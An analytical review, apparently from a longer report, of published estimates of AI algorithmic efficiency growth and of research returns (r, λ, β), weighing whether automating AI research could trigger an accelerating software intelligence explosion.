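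Even with fixed hardware, progress could be faster than one doubling every eight years. The benefit of a scale-dependent discovery depends on how much compute a company already has, so the company can benefit without buying more. On these estimates, a company with 2023 levels of compute that was still using LSTMs could have made a 352-fold efficiency gain by switching to transformers. The eight-year figure therefore describes a period of small refinements in which nobody finds a successor to the transformer.

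According to Gundlach and colleagues, design changes have been rare, with long periods of refinement between them. A large automated workforce might find the next change sooner, but it could need large experiments to recognise it, because such designs can look unremarkable in small runs.

### Better data and progress that estimates miss

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Millidge notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by AI and aimed at the skills they want models to learn. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including the methods that made it possible to train models by trial and error.

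In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much newer data and newer methods each improved compute efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 calculations per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the oldest method to the newest improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

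Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they seem to overlap a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found a combined gain of 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Multiplying gains measured one at a time can therefore exaggerate total progress.

Patel and Han compared different years at the same compute budget, which is closer than a historical trend to the situation of a company with fixed hardware. But their budget was tiny by current standards. Small models benefit most from careful data selection because they can absorb so little, whereas some design improvements only help in larger runs. Most of the newer text collections are also selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to the gains from selecting more carefully. Synthetic data might get around that limit, but the experiment didn't include it.

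Automated researchers could be well suited to improving training data. Patel and Han relay a comment from Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements are the kind such researchers could find by training on different data and seeing what works. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that the past year's progress more likely came from better data than from scale, because capabilities improved while training compute grew little.

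Distillation can reduce the compute needed for training much more than the compute needed for running a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train, but it was only 40% smaller, so running it would take about 40% less compute if compute is proportional to size. Distillation can make copies cheaper, but Ho notes that it doesn't give a developer higher capabilities than the larger model already has.

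Published estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason after its initial training on a large body of text. Developers disclose too little about how much compute they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

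In an earlier analysis, Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated that the shift to reasoning models improved training efficiency roughly tenfold. But these models also write much more before they answer, which makes each copy more expensive to run. The training gain therefore does not translate into a tenfold increase in the number of copies.

### The estimates in one unit

The table converts each estimate to doublings a year, the unit that is easiest to compare with r.

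| What the estimate covers | Source | Gain per year | Doublings per year (range) | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training, best guess | Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.3 (1.0–5.6) | 3.6 months |
| Training, combined benchmarks | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 (0–5.6) | 4.6 months |
| Running, science questions | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2-fold | 1.7 (0.6–2.8) | 7.1 months |
| Training, language models, 2012–2023 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.4 (0.8–2.7) | 8.4 months |
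| Training, image classification | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 1.3 (0.5–3.0) | 9 months |
| Training, AlexNet level, 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Training, small models, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) | 18 months |
| Training, gains that don't depend on scale | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.09-fold | 0.13 | 8 years |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Patel and Han's, for example, covers only one standard deviation and leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether small models are representative.

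The inference estimate is about 13 times the scale-independent one, mainly because it includes every non-hardware improvement that lowered prices, while the scale-independent estimate excludes the transformer and better data. Patel and Han's estimate falls between them because it includes data but can't capture gains that appear only in large runs. The faster training estimates cover more recent models and include some post-training. They also depend heavily on how much capability the researchers attribute to extra compute, because the researchers count any remaining gain as better software.

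*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages four of the estimates, giving half the weight to inference prices and a sixth each to the 2012–2023 language-model trend, image classification and the scale-independent gains. The result is 1.3 doublings a year, with a range from 0.6 to 2.9. But the scale-independent gains are only part of total progress, so including them biases the average downward. Without them, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the average is about 1.6. This matters because uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all its other inputs together.

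The choice of rate also affects the timing because, if r stays the same, every interval in the growth equation is proportional to the time the first doubling takes. The 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold rise in the pace of progress would become about 27 months at the inference rate, and almost six years at the rate Patel and Han measured. A slower rate would also lower the estimate of r, because r compares growth in efficiency with growth in research effort.

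## How much efficiency does each doubling of research effort buy?

To estimate r, researchers need the growth rates of both efficiency and research effort. Nobody measures research effort directly, so they count something that should grow with it, such as the number of people publishing in a field or working at a company. They can then divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, or fit the Jones equation to a detailed historical record. The two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of three on the same data, which is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

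### A worked example from computer chess

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried both methods on Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. They also know that doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so a version that gains 99 points on the same hardware counts as a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to check whether proposed changes made the program stronger.

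Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23% a year. Dividing the first by the second gives:

r ≈ 0.55 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 2.4

If both growth rates are continuous, the number of tests doubled about every three years, and efficiency doubled about 2.4 times in that time. A loop with an r of 2.4 would accelerate quickly.

The division gives r only when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, so that the boost from rising effort exactly cancels the drag from rising difficulty. Young projects often don't meet this condition. While improvements are easy to find, a project's efficiency may grow faster than its effort can sustain, and the division then gives an r that is too high.

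Fitting the equation avoids the assumption of steady growth. In its simplest form, the method takes logarithms of both sides:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln δ + λ · ln L − β · ln A

Each stretch of the historical record gives one such equation. The fit gives a high λ if progress tended to speed up when effort rose, and a high β if progress tended to slow down as efficiency rose. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used a version that includes random variation, and looked for the values of λ and β that made the actual record most likely. They allowed for sudden jumps because the program's efficiency rose sharply in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to judge positions.

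The record contains 255 measurements of efficiency. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83, about a third of what the division gave. At that r, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, the two estimates differ because the rest of the 55% annual growth came from early gains that were already running out.

The standard error on r is 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible. The number of tests also may not be a good measure of effort. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a model in which tests had no effect. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly determines effort. This could make the estimate too high or too low.

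### When effort and efficiency grow together

Most records are less useful than the one for Stockfish. For the US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues get 0.25 from the same data. The data cover 67 years, but researcher numbers and productivity rose so closely together (with a correlation of 0.974) that the data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. This is less of a problem for estimating their ratio, provided that research drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues could not confirm that from the data, because a model in which researcher numbers had no effect on productivity fitted almost as well.

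Other technologies have much higher values. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for computing hardware, meaning that the cost of a calculation halved seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. But Chan and colleagues point out that spending pays for equipment as well as people, so estimates based on spending are higher than they would be for labour alone. The wide variation between fields is a reason to use data from AI itself where possible.

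The available AI data usually include only one average growth rate for efficiency, which is too little to fit the Jones equation in the ordinary way. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, starting with a very wide range of possible values and giving more weight to those that fitted the observed growth rate. Their starting distribution for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. For image recognition, a single growth rate moved the median to 1.44 and narrowed the interval to between 0.82 and 2.42.

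They did the same for three other fields: reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form; and linear programming solvers, which find the best way to allocate resources under constraints. They measured effort in each field by the number of different authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. In image recognition, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of authors gives 1.45. Since efficiency doubled every nine months, this implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

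In all four fields, the median falls between 1, the calculation's starting value, and the result of simply dividing the two growth rates. The Bayesian method therefore adds a useful range of uncertainty, but little information about r beyond those rates. Only SAT solvers have a 90% interval entirely above 1, and the underlying efficiency estimate is weak. It comes from a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this into a doubling every two years, the traditional pace of hardware improvement.

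Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because it has the best data, and calls it weak evidence against an accelerating loop. But chess programs have little in common with the systems that might automate research. Forethought gives more weight to the estimate for image recognition, which it considers more relevant to advanced AI. That estimate uses a single growth rate, which can't show whether progress was slowing down, and a slowdown is what made the division so misleading for Stockfish.

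### Adjusting the estimate for frontier AI

Forethought also gives a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large amounts of data, while computer science degrees and programming jobs in the United States grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Forethought treats with particular caution. American graduates and programmers are a crude proxy for the number of people who invent algorithms, and nearly half of the classes of algorithm hardly improved.

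These estimates leave out improvements made after training, which a company can combine with more efficient training. They also leave out the possibility that a more capable system is a better researcher as well as a cheaper one. Forethought thinks each of these factors could as much as double r. Its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 under historical conditions, and between about 0.5 and 2 when the hardware supply stops growing.

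Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time, starting from image recognition.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve systems after the initial training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Hardware for experiments stops growing | 3 |
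| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers find many of the easier improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

The first multiplication is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and choose 2. The 9/16 is the ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition given earlier, nine months and about 15 months, though they round the second up to 16. The longer doubling time holds performance fixed at AlexNet's level. The two estimates also cover different years and use different methods, so the difference between them may not be due to hardware scale alone.

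Davidson and Houlden suppose that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude gained. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5. If returns worsen more sharply near the limits, r could stay higher for longer and then drop faster.

The outcome is very sensitive to these choices. Without the two upward adjustments, the same proportional reductions would take r from 1.4 to about 0.4. Without the three downward ones, r would stay at 4. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, which they report as about 60%. The percentage therefore comes from their judgement about the range, not from a statistical test.

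Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 also isn't directly comparable with the 1.4 for image recognition, because it describes the return on extra research labour while hardware for experiments stays fixed. They divide a λ of 0.6 by a β of 0.25 to get 2.4, then halve it because they attribute only half of software progress to research labour. Forethought's range from 0.5 to 2 is the closest equivalent to their 1.2.

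### Estimates for language models

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who applied the Bayesian method to image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimate is 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from just above 1, at 1.07, to 3.21.

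Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure of effort for language models, combining OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency improved threefold. To combine staff and compute, they weighted each by its share of research spending, with two-thirds for compute. In doublings a year, the calculation is:

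growth of effort ≈ ⅔ × 1.88 + ⅓ × 1.23 ≈ 1.66

r ≈ 1.59 ÷ 1.66 ≈ 0.96

Changing the measure of effort therefore halves the estimate for language models, to below 1. The lower estimate is the return when staff and hardware grow together, as they have until now.

| Source and field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Range | Does the range include 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues: chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | Yes |
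| Erdil and colleagues: image recognition | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues: reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues: SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | No |
| Erdil and colleagues: linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Yes |
| Forethought: AI software | Judgement from several fields | None given | 1–4 | At its lower end |
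| Forethought: AI software, fixed hardware | Judgement from several fields | None given | 0.5–2 | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden: AI software, fixed hardware | Authors, then judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill: image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill: reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill: language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | No |
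| Ho and Whitfill: language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None given | – |

The ranges for Erdil and colleagues and for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals. The interval for chess was calculated from the estimate's standard error. Forethought chose its range by judgement, as did Davidson and Houlden. More recently, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

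The number of rows with central values above 1 overstates the case for acceleration, because the rows share much of their data. Image recognition and reinforcement learning each appear twice in the table, and Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from the same image-recognition result.

Uncertainty about staff growth alone can change the answer. Staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, by the estimates given earlier. Dividing three of the efficiency rates from the previous section by each end of that range gives values of r from 0.4 to 2.6.

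| Efficiency measure | Doublings a year | r if staff doubles yearly | r if staff triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, small models | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Running, science questions | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Training, combined benchmarks | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

All six values count only people, which makes them too high if more hardware also contributed to the gains.

### Which way the errors push

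A count of authors or papers in one field leaves out useful work from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, and this technique draws heavily on work in computer vision. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than language modelling, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and the estimate of r is too low. Counts of company staff have the same problem. Companies have probably expanded faster than universities, so including academic researchers would raise the estimate.

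The count can also be too broad. Most computer vision papers have nothing to do with language models, and including a large, slow-growing body of irrelevant work makes r too high. Counting academic ideas may also overstate their contribution, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of a frontier system until someone tests them there. Chan and colleagues conclude that the choice of fields could bias the estimate in either direction.

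Even an exact headcount would not measure changes in how much each person contributes. Suppose a company triples its staff in a year, but the new recruits are less able on average, so useful effort only doubles. If efficiency also triples that year, dividing by headcount gives an r of 1, but the true figure is about 1.6. AI tools have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies developing them. Research effort at those companies may therefore have grown faster than headcount, which would make recent estimates of r too high.

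Hardware growth is probably the most serious source of upward bias. Researchers had more compute every year to run experiments and train larger systems. Counting only people as research effort attributes to them everything the extra hardware made possible. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.3, compared with 0.96 when compute counts as part of the effort. The scale-dependent gains described in the previous section also bias the estimates upward.

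In the other direction, most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from software that lets a model use tools. The headcount may still include the people who do this work, which makes r too low because their effort is counted without their results. Forethought suggests a correction of up to a factor of two for these gains and others that multiply with better training, such as methods that make a system think faster. That is about as large as its reduction for fixed hardware, so making only one of the two corrections could easily put r on the wrong side of 1.

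For some errors, we don't know whether they make the estimates too high or too low. Modeling the loop requires estimates of inference efficiency, but the image recognition data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs to learn a task. The estimates for chess and the two kinds of solver measure how much computation a program needs to run, but these programs are very different from language models. Chan and colleagues would like a single measure of software quality that includes both training and inference, but nobody has yet worked out how to weigh one against the other.

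Short records also make the Jones equation hard to fit. It has three unknown constants, so even without random variation, fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different times. Researchers who have only an average growth rate must assume that progress was steady. If AI is like Stockfish and its early gains were unusually easy, this assumption makes the estimate of r too high. If progress has recently sped up, for example because of reasoning models, the average understates current returns.

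All of these estimates also describe research by a human workforce that grew at most a few-fold a year, whereas full automation might multiply the workforce by thousands. The Jones equation sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it would predict any amount of progress in five minutes. It therefore overestimates how fast progress would be after a sudden expansion, even if the historical value of r is right.

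### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records, and experiments would now teach them more. They propose, among other things, measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. If data accounts for most of it, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might be able to improve the data too, by filtering it or writing new problems. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets, described in the previous section, is an experiment of this kind on small models.

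Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each improves the software. Random assignment would break the link between staff and hardware that makes the historical data hard to interpret. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, researchers' work would explain more of the past gains, and the upward bias from growing hardware would be small. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work well in small training runs still do so in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with experiments that use little compute.

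None of these experiments alone would measure r. A direct test would need to measure both λ and β on fixed hardware. Experimenters could find λ by doubling the size of a research team without giving it more compute and measuring how much faster it improves the software. They could find β by keeping a team the same size and measuring how much longer each doubling of efficiency takes than the one before. The loop accelerates if the speedup from doubling the team is a larger factor than the slowdown from one doubling of efficiency to the next.

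Suppose that doubling the team makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that each doubling of efficiency takes a team of constant size 1.4 times as long as the last. Then λ is 0.58 and β is 0.49, so r is 1.2 and the loop accelerates. If each doubling took 1.6 times as long as the last, r would be 0.86 and the loop would fade. The experiment would have to be precise enough to tell 1.4 from 1.6, which probably means following many teams through several doublings each. With human researchers, that could take years. The trial would be easier to repeat with teams of AI agents, but the results might not apply to more capable agents.

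Cost is another obstacle, because testing whether an improvement works at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this limitation, and also that an experiment could produce good data for a model that is wrong. A cheaper option is to use records that companies already have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring frontier developers to report standard measures of their research. To estimate r, developers would need to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Such records would replace some of the guesswork about effort, but the effects of staff and hardware would still be hard to separate because the two have grown together.

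One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that new experiments would add much to what ordinary machine-learning research already covers. The commenter would rather study which tasks AI systems must master before they can take over research, and what stands in the way. For instance, systems may need too many examples to learn a task, or fail to keep learning once they are in use. Studying those obstacles would help predict when full automation might arrive, but r could still be above or below 1 once it did.

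## Are more copies enough if people must still do some of the work?

In the Jones equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli illustrates the problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. By the same reasoning, a company could make up for any weakness in its AI system by running more copies.

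Tadepalli finds this implausible. If the research includes tasks that none of the students can do, adding students won't help. The loop has the same weakness if AI systems take over most of the research but leave some of it to people, because efficiency gains would increase the number of copies but not the number of people whose work they depend on.

### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, splits AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share, α. Within that share, AI copies and people can substitute for each other.

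The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines how much the human-only tasks hold back the rest. It describes how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, it can't, just as a car factory with spare wheels but no engines can't build more cars. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra work of one kind helps, but the scarce kind still limits the total. Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

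Let H be the human staff and X the AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. Even with unlimited copies, total research effort can't rise above this ceiling:

H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0 and AI can do half the tasks, total effort can't exceed 2H, because the staff can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If σ is 0.61, the limit is about 5.9H. Total effort also can't exceed H + X, which is all the labour available. The table applies Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.61 and gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

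| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10H | X = 1,000H | X = 10,000H | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 320 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 7,800 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, efficiency gains soon stop helping. A company with 2,000 human researchers and 20 million automated ones has 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, but this lets it achieve little more than ten times as much. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't get faster come to determine the overall pace.

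Capability gains also have limited effect without more copies. When AI labour is ten times human labour (H), extending AI from 90% of the tasks to 99% adds almost nothing, because the company has to spread the same copies over more tasks. It eventually has so few copies on each task that it does better to move some people back to work that AI can already do. Research effort then stays at 11H, the sum of the two workforces.

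### The two conditions

As AI improves, the share of research tasks it can do and the supply of AI labour both grow. Here A stands for the general level of AI technology, not for efficiency alone. A 1 percent increase in A raises efficiency, and therefore the supply of AI labour, by η (eta) percent. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ (mu) percent, which raises the ceiling those tasks place on research effort by μ/(1−σ) percent. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as whichever of AI labour and this ceiling grows more slowly.

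The next step is the same as in the Jones equation. Duplicated effort multiplies the gain by λ, and the rising difficulty of finding improvements takes away β percent. For acceleration to last, the gain has to exceed β under both limits:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return, r_E, is the simpler model's r applied to inference efficiency. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

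Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5 and η is 1, so r_E is 1.4. If AI takes over 13% of the remaining human-only work with each doubling of A, then μ is 0.2 and, with σ at 0.61, r_C is 0.72. The loop may speed up for a while if AI labour is still scarce compared with the ceiling, but it eventually fades. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more than 18% of the remaining work with each doubling, or more than 39% if σ were 0.

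These conditions allow acceleration even though people always keep some of the work. In an influential 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?*, if the remaining human tasks are important enough, growth accelerates only if machines take over invention completely. The results differ because Tadepalli lets the human-only share keep shrinking. A share that stayed at 5% would eventually hold progress back, but one that falls from 5% to 2% to 1% may not, if it falls quickly enough.

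### Estimating the automated share from task lengths

There is no complete list of AI research tasks or record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses task length instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

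For example, among the METR test tasks that Tadepalli uses, those longer than eight hours account for 37% of the total hours. If those tasks represented AI research, a model with an eight-hour horizon could do 63% of the work. To extend the calculation to longer horizons, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, so that each doubling of the horizon, h, removes the same fraction of the remaining human-only work:

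1 − α = constant × h^(−k)

The exponent k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46% of that growth to software because larger training runs also contributed. On these figures, software progress alone automates about 69% of the remaining human-only work each year.

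The estimate of k comes from very few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. A months-long research project with no agreed measure of success could be hard for AI for reasons other than its length.

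The evidence doesn't fit well with the assumption that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length and none beyond it, either. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities because AI could keep getting better at research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. If that is happening, the share of work that only people can do is shrinking more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

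### What the calibration gives

As with r, each return is a ratio of growth rates if past growth was steady. Tadepalli estimates that research labour grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers at frontier companies. Efficiency grew at 0.92, the average of 1.3 doublings a year given earlier, and the human-only share shrank at about 1.16:

r_E = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

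r_C = 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The efficiency return is barely above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and acceleration requires at least 2 times. The capability return has a much larger margin. Each doubling of effort cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and from 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C. Even so, r_C falls below 1 only under more than one pessimistic assumption. With the other inputs unchanged, r_C would be about 1.4 if either σ were 0 or k were 0.52, and 0.54 if both were.

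The estimate of the efficiency return, r_E, is more sensitive to assumptions. Without the scale-independent gains, which bias the average efficiency rate downward, r_E would be about 1.26. If research effort includes both staff and hardware for experiments, it grew at 1.15, Tadepalli's upper figure, and r_E falls to 0.80. With both changes, r_E is 0.94. Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. That would put r_E above 4, but it is well outside the range in the simulation.

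To see how often both conditions hold, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates.

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so the loop accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so in this model the number of copies is more likely to limit the loop than the range of tasks they can do. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. The loop never accelerates in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but does so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

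The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose and weighted the ranges, and every draw assumes that the model is right, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate, for example, would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to roughly 70%. The growth rates also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and the inference prices running from April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli says that data this noisy can't support a precise probability. The simulation does show that published estimates don't settle the question, and that better measurements of efficiency would help most.

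### What the task model leaves out

Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run automated researchers. It includes no hardware for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that hardware would stop the loop.

The model also can't represent research judgement beyond human level. It defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so a system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli's efficiency rate comes mostly from the falling cost of reaching a fixed test score, which wouldn't reflect such an improvement, so r_E could be too low. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of r to allow for more capable researchers, and an adjustment half that size would raise Tadepalli's figure well above 1.

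The Radford objection still applies within a single task, because the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable there too. In the model, many adequate attempts at choosing a research direction can equal one outstanding choice. Tadepalli accepts that this is more plausible for one task than for research as a whole. But a researcher like Radford probably contributes most by choosing directions, and that is also where extra attempts seem least likely to make up for weaker judgement.

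Finally, the human-only share never reaches zero. If AI did take over every task, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition, that r is above 1, would remain.

### Partial automation across the economy

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up any field of research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The third greatly affects how much automation a feedback loop needs.

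*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others. For instance, better AI software helps people design better chips, and better chips can run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. If these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

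Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to reach the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have historically been much higher in hardware. In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

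Neither result applies to a loop that runs on software alone, since both rely on better chips and reinvested income. Both also set σ to 1, which removes the ceiling, so with enough copies research effort can grow without limit even if AI does only a small share of the tasks. If σ is still 1 but hardware is fixed, one percent more AI labour raises research effort by α percent, so by the Jones equation, α must exceed 1/r. At Tadepalli's r_E of 1.07, AI would need to do about 93% of the tasks. Most of the gap between 13% and 93% therefore comes from the links to the rest of the economy.

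Davidson and colleagues expect bottlenecks to matter in practice. When σ is below 1, each additional AI worker contributes less as the human-only tasks become scarcer, and growth slows. They find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this effect, which is the same idea as Tadepalli's capability condition. Chan and colleagues cite the result as indirect evidence that human-only tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. Tadepalli tries to fill part of that gap with a calculation from time horizons.

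### Low-hanging fruit

In Tadepalli's model, AI copies can keep producing useful work on any task they have mastered. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) doubt that research works this way in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents pick faster and more cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Once those branches are bare, adding more agents achieves nothing.

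Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach, N the spending on agents and P the spending on people, with a and b the rates at which each finds apples. The share left on the tree is:

q · e^(−aN − bP) + (1 − q) · e^(−bP)

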